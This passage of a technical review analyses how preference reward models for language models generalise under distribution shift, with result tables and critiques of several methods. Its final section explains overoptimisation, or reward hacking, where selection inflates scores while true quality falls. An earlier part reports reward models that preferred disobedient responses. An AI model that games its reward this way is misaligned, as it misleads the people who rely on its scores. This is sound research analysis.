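| HelpSteer3 | HelpSteer3 | 74.0 / 75.7 | 79.3 / 79.2 | 75.7 / 72.7 | 77.6 / 76.1 |
| HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | 53.0 / 59.4 | 61.0 / 58.4 | 54.4 / 59.4 | 61.2 / 56.8 |
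| HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback | 63.9 / 67.4 | 73.5 / 71.9 | 68.7 / 67.6 | 71.8 / 72.1 |
| Anthropic Helpful | Anthropic Helpful | 69.5 / 71.1 | 72.6 / 71.3 | 72.6 / 71.5 | 72.9 / 73.8 |
| Anthropic Helpful | HelpSteer3 | 64.3 / 61.6 | 67.8 / 65.4 | 68.9 / 67.2 | 66.3 / 70.6 |
| Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback | 65.5 / 68.6 | 71.5 / 75.2 | 70.5 / 73.7 | 71.1 / 74.3 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 74.9 / 77.0 | 77.3 / 77.4 | 76.7 / 76.6 | 77.8 / 77.8 |
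| UltraFeedback | HelpSteer3 | 64.5 / 67.2 | 71.3 / 69.7 | 70.3 / 70.8 | 70.5 / 69.7 |
| UltraFeedback | Anthropic Helpful | 62.1 / 62.1 | 64.7 / 63.0 | 62.7 / 63.5 | 66.6 / 65.2 |
| Anthropic Harmless | Anthropic Harmless | 70.0 / 71.8 | 72.5 / 72.7 | 73.1 / 73.3 | 73.4 / 73.3 |
| Anthropic Harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF | 90.8 / 88.0 | 92.6 / 93.2 | 92.7 / 90.0 | 93.4 / 88.5 |
| Anthropic Harmless | RAIL | 88.5 / 82.7 | 90.2 / 87.5 | 88.5 / 83.3 | 89.0 / 84.4 |
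| PKU-SafeRLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF | 85.9 / 88.0 | 89.3 / 88.1 | 90.8 / 88.8 | 91.4 / 90.2 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Anthropic Harmless | 61.6 / 63.6 | 64.9 / 64.5 | 64.2 / 64.9 | 65.0 / 65.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RAIL | 77.0 / 81.5 | 81.2 / 81.5 | 79.2 / 83.4 | 81.6 / 82.4 |
| RAIL | RAIL | 89.2 / 89.3 | 91.1 / 92.0 | 90.2 / 88.8 | 90.7 / 89.3 |
| RAIL | Anthropic Harmless | 68.6 / 67.8 | 70.2 / 69.6 | 71.1 / 69.3 | 71.2 / 69.2 |
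| RAIL | PKU-SafeRLHF | 93.6 / 91.2 | 96.5 / 95.3 | 95.7 / 93.0 | 95.3 / 93.7 |

The Llama model trained on HelpSteer3 with gold labels scores 79.3% on HelpSteer3 and 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful, a drop of 18 points. Part of that drop occurs because Anthropic Helpful is harder for every model. Even when trained on Anthropic Helpful, the same model scores only 72.6% on it. The difference between 72.6% and 61.0%, which is 11.7 points before rounding, is a fairer measure of the shift's effect.

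Averaged over all 24 shifted cases, this gap is 5.2 points with gold labels, but it is much larger for helpfulness (about 8.4 points) than for harmlessness (2.0). The harmlessness figure is low partly because models trained on gold labels from the other two harmlessness datasets beat the PKU-SafeRLHF model on its own test set by 3 to 7 points. Noisier labels in the PKU-SafeRLHF training set could explain this, but the study doesn't test that.

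Replacing gold labels with weak ones adds another 1.2 points on average, for a total of 6.4. About four-fifths of the loss therefore occurs even in models trained on gold labels, and better labels from the same source wouldn't remove it. Individual cases vary widely. With weak labels, the Llama model lost another 6.6 points between HelpSteer3 and Anthropic Helpful, while the Qwen model trained on Anthropic Helpful did 1.9 points better on HelpSteer3 than it did with gold labels.

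### Measuring transfer from a weak teacher

Le and colleagues compare each student with its teacher. If $A_m(S,T)$ is the accuracy of a student trained on dataset $S$ and tested on dataset $T$, and $A_w(S,T)$ is the teacher's, the three measures are

$$\text{WRG} = A_m(S,S) - A_w(S,S), \qquad \text{AOG} = A_m(S,T) - A_w(S,T)$$

$$\text{NTS} = \text{AOG} - \max\big(0,\; A_w(S,S) - A_m(S,S)\big)$$

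Weak-to-strong raw gain (WRG) is the student's lead on the dataset it trained on, and absolute out-of-distribution gain (AOG) is its lead on a new dataset. The net transfer score (NTS) subtracts any drop in the student's performance on the dataset it trained on.

In a method called SEAM, the large model writes reasons for and against each response and the small one picks the label. With Llama trained on HelpSteer3, SEAM beat the teacher by 9.95 points on Anthropic Helpful, the best result for that pair of datasets. But it scored 15.67 points below the teacher on HelpSteer3, and subtracting that gap gives an NTS of −5.72.

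All three measures depend on how good the teacher is, so a high value can accompany poor accuracy. Anchoring has an 8.19-point lead on Anthropic Helpful, but the teacher there was barely better than chance, at 53.0%. An older measure, the share of the gap between the teacher and the gold-trained model that the student recovers, is even worse, reaching 4,200% in one case because the gap is only 0.08 points.

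### Representation anchoring

Le and colleagues suspect that training on one dataset pulls the model's internal features towards that dataset and damages general features it had learned before. Their remedy, representation anchoring, keeps a frozen copy of the original model and penalises the student for moving away from it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{weak}} + \lambda\big[D(x,y_A) + D(x,y_B)\big], \qquad D(x,y) = \frac{1}{dT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|h_t - h_t^{\text{ref}}\big\|^2$$

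Here $h_t$ is the list of $d$ numbers that the student's last layer computes for token $t$ of the response, $h_t^{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen copy's list, and $T$ is the number of tokens. The penalty excludes the prompt's tokens. The frozen copy adds about 14% to training time and is not used after training.

Anchoring reduced the average loss on new datasets from 6.4 to 5.5 points and beat plain weak-label training in 17 of the 24 shifted cases. It also improved accuracy on the students' own test sets by an average of 1.1 points. Since this gain is at least as large as the gain on new datasets, anchoring may work mainly by stopping the student from copying the teacher's mistakes. That would fit the breakdown by cause, in which anchoring cuts the loss from weak labels from 1.2 points to 0.2 but doesn't reduce the 5.2 points that gold-trained models also lose.

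Two details weaken the result. The researchers chose $\lambda = 10^{-4}$ using Llama trained on HelpSteer3, and the two shifted tests in that setting account for 45% of the total gain on new datasets. Without them, the average gain is about 0.6 points instead of 0.9. The paper's accuracy table and its table of gains also differ by up to 0.9 points in 7 of the 36 results for anchoring.

The method fails for Qwen between HelpSteer3 and Anthropic Helpful, where the anchored student scores 56.8%, below its small teacher's 59.4%. Changing $\lambda$ or the layer didn't help. The model trained on gold labels also scores below the teacher, at 58.4%, so weak labels can't be the whole explanation. Anchoring also lowered accuracy for Llama between Anthropic Helpful and HelpSteer3, from 68.9% to 66.3%.

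Simpler ways to limit training recovered part of the gain. In the Llama and HelpSteer3 setting, stopping early and training fewer parameters both beat plain weak-label training on new data. On UltraFeedback, penalizing changes to the weights led to a 9.0-point lead over the teacher, compared with 7.9 for anchoring. On Anthropic Helpful, the penalty's lead was only 4.2 points, compared with 8.2 for anchoring.

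Some evidence supports the idea of damaged features. A simple classifier trained on the anchored model's internal features predicted gold preferences better than one trained on the unanchored model's, by 4.9 points on Anthropic Helpful and 0.9 on UltraFeedback. But the smallest of the three tested values of $\lambda$ worked best, and it let the features move furthest from the original, so staying closer is not always better. Low connectivity between the training pairs and the new test responses could also produce the same losses without any damage to the features.

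### The implicit score of DPO

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared the score implicit in a DPO-trained policy with the score from an explicit reward model trained on the same pairs. They trained three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, each on one of three datasets, and tested each on that dataset and five others.

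On the training dataset's own test set, average accuracy was about 76.6% for explicit models and 76.7% for DPO. On the other datasets, explicit models averaged 66.3% and DPO 63.5%. Lin and colleagues report that the explicit model won 52.4% of the comparisons on familiar data and 95.2% under shift. Across their five shifted settings, DPO's accuracy was 3 points lower on average and 7 points lower at worst.

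Two of the five settings changed either the prompts or the responses, but not both. To test new prompts, the researchers trained on Reddit summaries and tested on news summaries judged by the same labellers. To test new responses, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts and had newer language models write the answers. The explicit model did better in both settings.

Both kinds of score lost at least 10 points on new datasets, so the choice between them matters less than the shift, though some of the drop came from harder test sets. For the smallest model, DPO did better than the other kind of score on 4 of the 15 combinations of training set and new test set, including transfer between two chat datasets, Arena and Nectar. When trained on Arena, it also did better on RewardBench (60.1% against 56.3%).

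The explicit model's advantage carried over to training. In each of two rounds, Lin and colleagues generated new responses, scored them, and retrained the policy on the best and worst. The policy's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit model's scores and to 11.1% with the implicit scores. This test used only the 2-billion-parameter model.

### Policies trained in one domain and used in another

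Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, evaluate the policy rather than the score. They trained two language models with DPO and four other preference methods and tested them in a new domain. The largest shift was from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news. The table shows how often a language-model judge preferred the Llama policy's summary to the reference summary.

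| Training | Reddit | News | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on Reddit preferences | 89.9 | 58.1 | 31.8 |
| PPO on Reddit preferences | 44.3 | 59.7 | −15.4 |
| GRPO on Reddit preferences | 62.6 | 58.8 | 3.8 |
| DPO on Reddit pairs with teacher-written winners | 90.5 | 62.9 | 27.6 |
| DPO on news pairs with teacher-written winners | 95.8 | 78.5 | 17.3 |
| Imitation of the teacher's news summaries, no preference training | 95.7 | 83.4 | 12.3 |

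PPO and GRPO are reinforcement-learning methods that use an explicit reward model. When trained on Reddit preferences, PPO, GRPO and DPO all score between 58% and 60% on news. GRPO's difference in the last column is small because it did worse on Reddit, so someone who only cares about news has little reason to choose it over DPO. Karouzos and colleagues instead conclude from this small difference that GRPO avoids over-specialising. The results also don't show the advantage of explicit scores that Lin and colleagues found.

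New data from the target domain helped far more than any choice of method. Training DPO to prefer a larger teacher model's summaries of news articles to the original references raised its win rate on news by 20 points. Teacher-written Reddit summaries raised it by only 5, so most of the benefit came from the domain rather than the teacher's quality. Training on a tenth of the data worked almost as well.

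Every winner in these pairs came from the teacher and every loser from the original dataset. The policy picked up the teacher's habits, as Pukdee and colleagues' result on independently drawn winners and losers would predict. About 10% of its news summaries used a stock sequence that opens with "The article discusses", close to the teacher's 10.5%, compared with 0.2% for the policy trained on Reddit. Semantic diversity, which measures how much repeated summaries of one article differ in meaning, fell from 0.46 for plain imitation of Reddit summaries to between 0.07 and 0.08 for DPO and similar methods, and the judge didn't penalise either the borrowed habits or the lost diversity.

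The judge also missed part of a smaller shift, from engineering to cooking questions. Win rates hardly changed, but some policies answered cooking questions in the style of an engineer. When the researchers told the judge to penalise the wrong style, the DPO policy trained on engineering fell by 3.8 points and the one trained on teacher-written cooking answers rose by 3.5.

### Testing reward models where they disagree

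Similarly, a fixed test set can reveal failures only on the kinds of pairs its makers thought to include. Good reward models agree on most ordinary pairs, so a random sample contains few pairs that distinguish between them. Once a benchmark is public, developers can also tune their models to it, deliberately or not.

Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, search for the pairs that separate two models. They first rescale each model's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. For reward models 1 and 2, they then pick the prompt and the two responses that maximise

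$$\Big|\big[s_1'(y_a) - s_1'(y_b)\big] - \big[s_2'(y_a) - s_2'(y_b)\big]\Big|$$

where $s'$ is the rescaled score. If model 1 puts response A ahead by 0.4 and model 2 puts B ahead by 0.3, the disagreement is 0.7. The search needs no labels, so it can cover a large pool of prompts, and a judge then decides only the selected pairs.

The researchers compared ten reward models on 1,000 prompts, each with five responses from different language models. They took the prompts from six benchmarks and rewrote them to be harder and less likely to appear in training data. Claude Sonnet 4 judged ten pairs of responses for each of the 45 pairings of reward models, or 450 pairs in total. On a sample of 200 pairs, its choices matched the majority choice of three human researchers 94.5% of the time.

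Skywork's older 27-billion-parameter model came first, agreeing with the judge on 91.6% of its pairs. The newer Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B came last with 24.9%, although it ranks much higher on RewardBench 2, a recent fixed benchmark. Pukdee and colleagues used a model from the same V2 series to label the test data in their comparison of four datasets, which is another reason to be cautious about their results.

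The method selects pairs on which two models disagree, so whenever one is right the other is wrong, and the ten agreement rates average almost exactly 50%. Adding a stronger model would lower the other models' rates without changing any of their scores. A rate of 24.9% therefore doesn't mean that the model is usually wrong.

The rescaling is a weak point because one extreme score can compress all of a model's other gaps, and the range also includes the arbitrary offsets between prompts. The ranking was stable over five runs with new prompts and responses, but repeating the same rescaling wouldn't reveal a bias caused by it. The judge's preferences may also matter. In several published examples, the losing model chose the shorter answer and the judge chose the more detailed one.

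Training on the selected pairs seems to help. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model on 4,500 of them, and its RewardBench 2 score rose from 56.8% to 59.9%. Its maths score rose by 4.5 points, but its score in the Focus category fell by 5.4.

### Predicting performance in use

There is little direct evidence on whether a benchmark score predicts how well a reward model works on new data. In a small test of this, Le and colleagues trained Llama reward models on three datasets and checked how often each model gave its highest score to the best of four responses to UltraFeedback prompts. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

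| Trained on | Method | Pairwise accuracy | Best of four chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | Weak labels | 69.6 | 45.2 |
| HelpSteer3 | Weak labels, confidence term | 70.5 | 47.1 |
| HelpSteer3 | Weak labels and anchoring | 72.1 | 48.9 |
| Anthropic Helpful | Weak labels | 70.3 | 44.2 |
| Anthropic Helpful | Weak labels, confidence term | 70.5 | 44.2 |
| Anthropic Helpful | Weak labels and anchoring | 70.7 | 45.2 |
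| UltraFeedback | Weak labels | 76.4 | 53.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Weak labels, confidence term | 75.5 | 52.8 |
| UltraFeedback | Weak labels and anchoring | 77.4 | 55.5 |

(The confidence term rewards the student for confident predictions, so that it copies fewer of the teacher's errors.)

Among models trained on the same dataset, those with higher pairwise accuracy were always better at selecting the best response. The relationship is weaker across datasets. The anchored model trained on Anthropic Helpful has slightly higher pairwise accuracy than the HelpSteer3 model with the confidence term, but it finds the best response 1.9 points less often. Pairwise accuracy on the target prompts is therefore a reasonable way to choose between training methods, but it is less reliable for choosing between reward models trained on different data, which is what most people use public benchmarks for.

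## Shortcut features and growing scores

When a score fails on new data, the cause is often in its training. A pairwise loss rewards any feature that separates the preferred responses from the others, including features that people don't care about. The logistic loss also keeps widening the score gap after the model ranks a pair correctly, so the model becomes more confident whether or not it has learned the right features.

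### A shortcut that fits the training pairs

In the worked example, the preferred response was higher by 1 on both correctness and length, and one gradient step on the logistic loss gave weights of (0.5, 0.5). Suppose that on another prompt, the correct response is higher than the wrong one by 1 on correctness but lower by 2 on length. Its score gap is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, so the model gives the wrong response a 62% chance of being preferred.

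Length is a shortcut here, a feature that predicts the preferred response in the training data without being the reason for the preference. Training on more pairs like the first wouldn't remove the shortcut.

Real datasets usually contain some counterexamples. Suppose the preferred response is always more correct by 1, and is longer by 1 in 80% of pairs and shorter by 1 in the other 20%. The first gradient step on the whole dataset gives weights of (0.5, 0.3), so the short correct response still loses by 0.1. With further steps, the weight on correctness grows without limit because the preferred response is more correct in every pair. The weight on length settles near log 2, or 0.69, so the short correct response eventually wins.

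A language model can also fit the counterexamples by memorising them, which leaves the shortcut in place. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) may have found an example in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*. They trained a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model on pairs in which the preferred response was always the shorter one, then tested it on pairs in which the longer one was always better. The model kept choosing short responses even when the longer response was better in 10% of its training pairs. Its training loss had fallen almost to zero, so it had fitted those counterexamples too. For most of the other shifts they tried, 6 counterexamples among 650 training pairs were enough to change the result completely.

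### What early reward models learned

The length test was one of 69 distribution shifts that Clymer and colleagues built for LLaMA reward models. Many of the shifts only changed the subject to a distant one, and the models remained accurate. For example, a model trained on Python problems was 84% accurate on questions about US history. Other shifts tested for particular mistakes, and accuracy on these was much lower. After training on ordinary instructions and exam questions, the model gave higher scores to disobedient responses when the prompt offered $100 for disobeying, and to accurate answers when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones.

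The models seemed to favour text typical of the internet. Perplexity is lower for text to which a language model assigns higher probability. A rule that always picks the response with lower perplexity matched the trained model's choice on 70% of the test pairs, while the model picked the response that was better at following the instruction on only 66%. Perplexity therefore predicted the model's choices slightly better than instruction-following did.

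It's less clear that the model had learned this rule as a shortcut. If it had, it should have followed the rule more closely the better the rule worked on its training pairs, but the correlation was only 0.2. Clymer and colleagues suggest instead that the model more easily picks up features that are common in the original training text.

Larger models did better on distant subjects but not on the probing shifts. The best of seven methods scored near or below chance on six of the benchmark's 15 shifts. The researchers picked those shifts partly because standard training failed on them, so this isn't a typical failure rate. The models are also from 2023, and much stronger ones now exist.

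### Scoring a response without its prompt

A model can also lower the loss by learning which responses look good in general, while ignoring the prompt. Preference datasets rarely contain the same two responses for different prompts, so little in the training data corrects this.

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the score gaps between paired responses depend on the prompt in QRM-Llama3-8B, a published reward model. They swapped each prompt for others from the same dataset and recomputed the gaps, which stayed centred on their original values. This agrees with LeVine and colleagues' finding that completely random prompts hurt accuracy less than expected.

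Mao and colleagues split the score gap between responses A and B into two parts:

$$\Delta(x, A, B) = \Delta_{\text{prompt}}(x, A, B) + \Delta_{\text{free}}(A, B)$$

The prompt-free gap, $\Delta_{\text{free}}$, measures which response the model would prefer if the prompt were unknown, as Mao and colleagues put it. They choose its value so that the remaining gap favours neither response on average:

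$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sigma\big(\Delta(x, A, B) - \Delta_{\text{free}}(A, B)\big)\Big] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Suppose response A scores 3 points higher than response B under one prompt and 2 points higher under another that is equally likely. The prompt-free gap is 2.5, which leaves +0.5 for the first prompt and −0.5 for the second. The method finds the prompt-free gap by binary search, so it needs no second model.

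The average gives more weight to prompts that are more likely to have produced the two responses. If only one prompt could have produced them, the whole gap counts as prompt-free, even if the model took full account of the prompt. The split therefore depends heavily on how the researchers approximate these weights. A large prompt-free gap isn't always a fault, since a clear answer is better than a muddled one under almost any prompt.

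During training, the method updates the model on pairs with small prompt-free gaps and puts the others back for later. To test it, the researchers built a dataset in which the preferred response was longer in 80% of pairs. As the model starts to favour length, the method keeps more of the counterexamples in each batch. The method raised a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench from 50.6% to 55.8%, a clear gain but still close to guessing.

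In another test, they copied some pairs, added an instruction to make the response as long or as short as possible, and reversed the preference to match. A model that takes account of the prompt can fit both versions. Standard training scored 52.0% without the copies and 46.4% with them, while the new method scored 51.6% with them. The new method recovered nearly all of that drop, but adding the copies brought no benefit.

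The results on ordinary data are stronger. Mao and colleagues trained on 300,000 pairs and compared their method with RRM, which adds constructed prompt–response pairs to the training data. The last column shows the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 when Llama reward models trained on SHP select the best of 32 responses.

| Training | RewardBench, Llama-3-8B | RewardBench, Mistral-7B | Win rate, best of 32 |
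|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 72 | 66 | 35.8 |
| RRM (data augmentation) | 77 | 70 | 41.1 |
| Small prompt-free gaps first | 82 | 75 | 44.7 |

Augmentation adds 4 to 5 points of accuracy, and reordering the existing data adds 9 to 10. RRM requires building and training on a larger dataset. Reordering needs no new data, but the model has to score each pair under many prompts to estimate the prompt-free gap. Mao and colleagues also warn that a real model's score may not be the simple sum of its two parts, so they don't use the prompt-related part as the final score.

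### Matched pairs and paraphrases

A more direct remedy is to match the two responses in each pair on the unwanted feature. If the weights on correctness and length both start at 0.5, and a pair has equal lengths and a correctness difference of 1, one logistic step adds 0.38 to the correctness weight and leaves the length weight at 0.5. Matching keeps the model from learning a length shortcut, but it doesn't remove one the model has already learned.

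A counterexample changes the length weight, sometimes by too much. One step on the pair whose correct response is shorter by 2 moves the weights to about (1.12, −0.74). Extra length now lowers a response's score instead of raising it, so the training data needs a balance of pairs with longer and shorter correct responses.

Removing every effect of length could make the score worse because, as *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) points out, more detailed responses are usually both better and longer. According to the same paper, earlier remedies handle only one kind of bias or only linear correlations. For example, two responses of equal length can still differ in headings and bold text. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) takes a broader approach by compressing the model's internal representation to filter out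 details irrelevant to preference, without specifying them in advance.

Training on paraphrases is another way to avoid listing every shortcut. *reWordBench* (2025) trains a reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. With weights of 0.5 on both length and correctness, a paraphrase that adds 2 to the length and leaves correctness unchanged raises the score by 1. Penalizing that difference pushes the weight on length towards zero. The penalty would not affect this weight if the paraphrases kept the original length.

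The method reduced the accuracy lost on altered inputs, including some changed in ways very different from paraphrasing. It didn't help on safety prompts, presumably because the training data, HelpSteer2, has no explicit safety examples. It also requires a paraphrase of each training response and extra computation to score it. A model that gave every response the same score would pass any test of robustness to paraphrase, so *reWordBench* also checks output quality. A language-model judge preferred outputs obtained with the paraphrase-trained model to those obtained with a standard one.

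### Scores that keep growing

Suppose training continues on the first pair of the worked example, with no counterexamples. After 27 steps with the logistic loss, the weights are about (2, 2). Since the first step, the gap on this training pair has grown from 1 to 4, and the loss has fallen from 0.313 to 0.018. On the pair with the short correct response, the gap has gone from −0.5 to −2, so the probability given to the wrong answer has risen from 62% to 88%.

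Pairwise accuracy hasn't changed, and the falling training loss gives no warning that some of the extra confidence is misplaced.

Disagreement between annotators should limit this growth, because when labels for a pair conflict, the logistic loss is lowest at a finite score gap. But many datasets have only one label per pair, which looks the same as unanimous agreement. A model flexible enough to fit each label separately can therefore keep widening the gaps, even where a second annotator would have disagreed.

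The hinge loss stops this growth once a pair reaches its target, so the model's weights stay at (1, 1) when it is trained on this pair, as in the worked example. But the short correct response still scores lower, now by 1, because the model has learned the same shortcut.

The target also limits score growth only on the training pairs. With weights of 1 on both correctness and length, a response that is worse by 1 on correctness and longer by 10 wins by 9 points. Stopping early or penalising large weights also slows the growth under the logistic loss, but like the target, these remedies limit the size of the weights without correcting the balance between them.

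### Hidden-state norms and the sum-to-zero penalty

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, trace the growth inside the network. A typical reward model computes its score by multiplying a list of numbers from its last layer, the hidden state $h$, by a list of weights $w$:

$$s(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y) = \|w\|\,\|h(x,y)\|\cos\psi$$

Here $\|h\|$ is the norm, or size, of the hidden state, and $\psi$ is the angle between the two lists. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, $\|w\|$ stayed near 1, while the differences between the hidden states of chosen and rejected responses grew and became more uneven. They claim that this dispersion of norms is the main reason accuracy keeps rising on familiar data but stalls or falls on new data.

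Their remedy is batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, which adds a penalty to the logistic loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{log}} + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big[s(x_i,y_{i,c}) + s(x_i,y_{i,r})\big]\right)^2$$

Here $B$ is the number of pairs in a training batch, $c$ and $r$ mark the chosen and rejected responses, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

To test it, they trained reward models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on 51,200 prompts from UltraFeedback, using two of the four responses to each prompt. ArmoRM, another reward model, supplied the labels. The test sets covered every combination of seen or unseen prompts with responses from seen or unseen language models. For seen prompts and seen response models, the test used the two responses left out of training.

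Hong and colleagues report results for three of the four conditions as Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between two rankings. Without ties, $(1+\tau)/2$ is the share of pairs in the right order, so all four conditions can be compared by pairwise accuracy. The following accuracies are averages over their four small models.

| Loss | Seen prompts, seen models | New prompts, seen models | Seen prompts, new models | New prompts, new models |
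|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 83.8 | 83.5 | 78.5 | 78.2 |
| Logistic with sum-to-zero penalty | 84.0 | 84.1 | 79.1 | 79.0 |
| Hinge | 83.6 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.1 |
| Logistic with an extra push on each score | 82.9 | 82.7 | 77.0 | 76.9 |
| Logistic with normalised scores | 81.0 | 81.1 | 74.8 | 74.7 |

With the logistic loss, the score drops by 0.3 points on new prompts and by 5.3 points on responses from new models. The new prompts still come from the same dataset, so this is a mild test. The larger drop may be partly because the new pairs are closer in quality. The training responses came from models as different as GPT-4 and Alpaca-7B, while the four new response models are all small and may write similarly good answers.

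The sum-to-zero penalty has the best average in every column. It beats the plain logistic loss by 0.2 points on familiar data and by 0.5 to 0.8 points under shift, so it recovers only a small part of the drop caused by the shift.

### Cause or association

Hong and colleagues have good evidence that norms spread out during training and that the penalised models have both less dispersion and higher accuracy. But this only shows that dispersion and accuracy are associated, and their other results weaken the case that dispersion causes the difference in accuracy.

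The loss with normalised scores provides the clearest evidence against score growth as the main cause of failure. It divides the gap by $\sqrt{s_c^2 + s_r^2}$, so multiplying every score by ten leaves the loss unchanged, and training gains nothing from larger scores. If growth were the main cause, this loss should have done well on new data, but it did worst in all four conditions. Hong and colleagues conclude that the norm carries information the model needs. That may be right, but it weakens the claim that dispersion is the main problem. The hinge loss also limits gaps, and its averages are slightly below those of the logistic loss.

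Hong and colleagues correctly predicted that the extra-push loss, which separately pushes each chosen score up and each rejected score down, would do worse than the plain logistic loss. They take this as support for their explanation, but the two losses differ in other ways. For example, the extra-push loss needs one score scale that works across prompts, a weakness it shares with the pointwise loss in *Skywork-Reward*.

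Scaling up every hidden state by the same factor does not reverse the ranking of any pair. Norm growth could cause ranking errors only if it were uneven, and the same shortcut could cause both the uneven growth and the errors. A better test would change the dispersion directly while keeping the training data and the fit to it the same.

The penalty's formula also doesn't match Hong and colleagues' description of it as a penalty on extreme scores, because it depends only on the batch average. A batch with scores of +5 and −5 averages zero and gets no penalty, and the same is true of +50 and −50. Differentiating the formula gives the same gradient for every score in the batch, $\bar{s}/B$, where $\bar{s}$ is the average and $B$ is the batch size. Hong and colleagues instead give a gradient proportional to each response's own score, which would be correct for a penalty on the average squared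 score.

As written, the penalty mainly fixes the zero point of the scores. Because each batch is a random sample, the penalty also weakly discourages pairs from differing in their average score, but it never directly penalises a wide gap between the two scores in a pair. The accuracy gains may be real, but the proposed mechanism doesn't explain them.

### Less reliance on style

Hong and colleagues tested the penalty in a larger experiment. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Skywork's preference data and evaluated it on RM-Bench, which varies the style of responses separately from their content. The worse response has the more elaborate style in the benchmark's hard pairs, the better response has it in the easy pairs, and the styles match in the normal pairs.

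| Penalty strength λ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

Without the penalty, accuracy is 40.6 points higher when style favours the better response than when it favours the worse one. The strongest penalty reduces this difference to 26.2 points. Hong and colleagues say that the penalised model captures subtle differences better, but its accuracy on pairs with matching styles falls by 1.5 points. Overall accuracy stays the same, and the model seems to rely less on style without getting better at judging content.

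The row without a penalty is Skywork's published model, which Hong and colleagues did not retrain. Other differences in training could therefore affect the comparison, although the weakest penalty gives nearly the same results as the published model. The results also change steadily as λ increases, which suggests that the penalty causes the differences.

This trade could still be worthwhile. Hong and colleagues cite the benchmark's creators, who found that accuracy on hard pairs correlated most strongly with the trained policy's performance, while accuracy on easy pairs barely correlated with it.

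They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with each reward model, using λ = 0.001 for the penalised one. The policy trained with the penalised model wrote responses 39% shorter on average, and its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 9.0%, compared with 8.4% for the other policy. Hong and colleagues call this a 7% gain, but that figure is relative, and the absolute difference of 0.6 percentage points is smaller than the error bars that Chittepu and colleagues reported on the same benchmark. The shorter responses are the more convincing result, and they fit the weaker preference for elaborate style on RM-Bench.

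## Errors that appear when items are selected by score

Selecting responses by a preference score changes the distribution of responses that the score is used to rank. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, so best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning favour overrated responses as well as good ones. This happens even if the prompts, annotators and reward model stay the same. Researchers call it overoptimisation or reward hacking when further selection raises the score but lowers true quality.

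### The best of sixteen

Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an error, $S = X + Z$. Quality and error are independent and normally distributed around 0, with standard deviations $\sigma_X$ and $\sigma_Z$. A response with score $s$ then has an expected quality of

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid S = s] = s \cdot \frac{\sigma_X^2}{\sigma_X^2 + \sigma_Z^2}$$

The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1, the scores have a standard deviation of 1.41, and the winning score averages 2.50 above the mean. On average, half of that is quality and half is error, so the chosen response is 1.25 above the mean in quality.

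If the responses are unfamiliar and the error's standard deviation doubles, only a fifth of the winning score is quality.

| Standard deviation of error | Pairwise accuracy | Average winning score | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1 | 75% | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 65% | 3.95 | 0.79 |

Somebody who saw only the winning scores would think the last case went best.

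Selection also favours unfamiliar responses, because their scores have larger errors. If 8 of the 16 responses have an error of 1 and the other 8 an error of 2, and both groups have the same spread of quality, the highest-scoring response comes from the second group about three times in four.

### When more candidates make the result worse

With normal errors, more candidates always help, though slowly. In the last row of the table, reaching a quality of 1.25 would take about 230 candidates, compared with 16 in the row above. More candidates keep helping because the tails of a normal distribution thin out very quickly. When both standard deviations are 1, a score of 10 is far more likely to come from a quality of 5 and an error of 5 than from an error of 10 alone, so a very high score is still good evidence of quality. Extreme values are less rare in a heavy-tailed distribution, so a single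 huge error becomes the more likely explanation for a very high score.

For example, suppose both standard deviations are 1, but a flaw in the model also adds 20 points to the score of one response in 1,000, whatever its quality. Such a response rarely appears among 16 candidates, and the average gain is 1.23. The gain rises to about 1.6 with 100 to 150 candidates. With 1,000 candidates, it falls to 0.97, because 63% of the time at least one response has a flawed score and one of these is selected.

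*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what happens as n grows, assuming that quality has a maximum and the error doesn't depend on quality. With normal errors, the selected quality approaches the maximum. With Laplace errors, whose tails thin out more slowly, it levels off below the maximum. With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually returns to the average quality of a random response.

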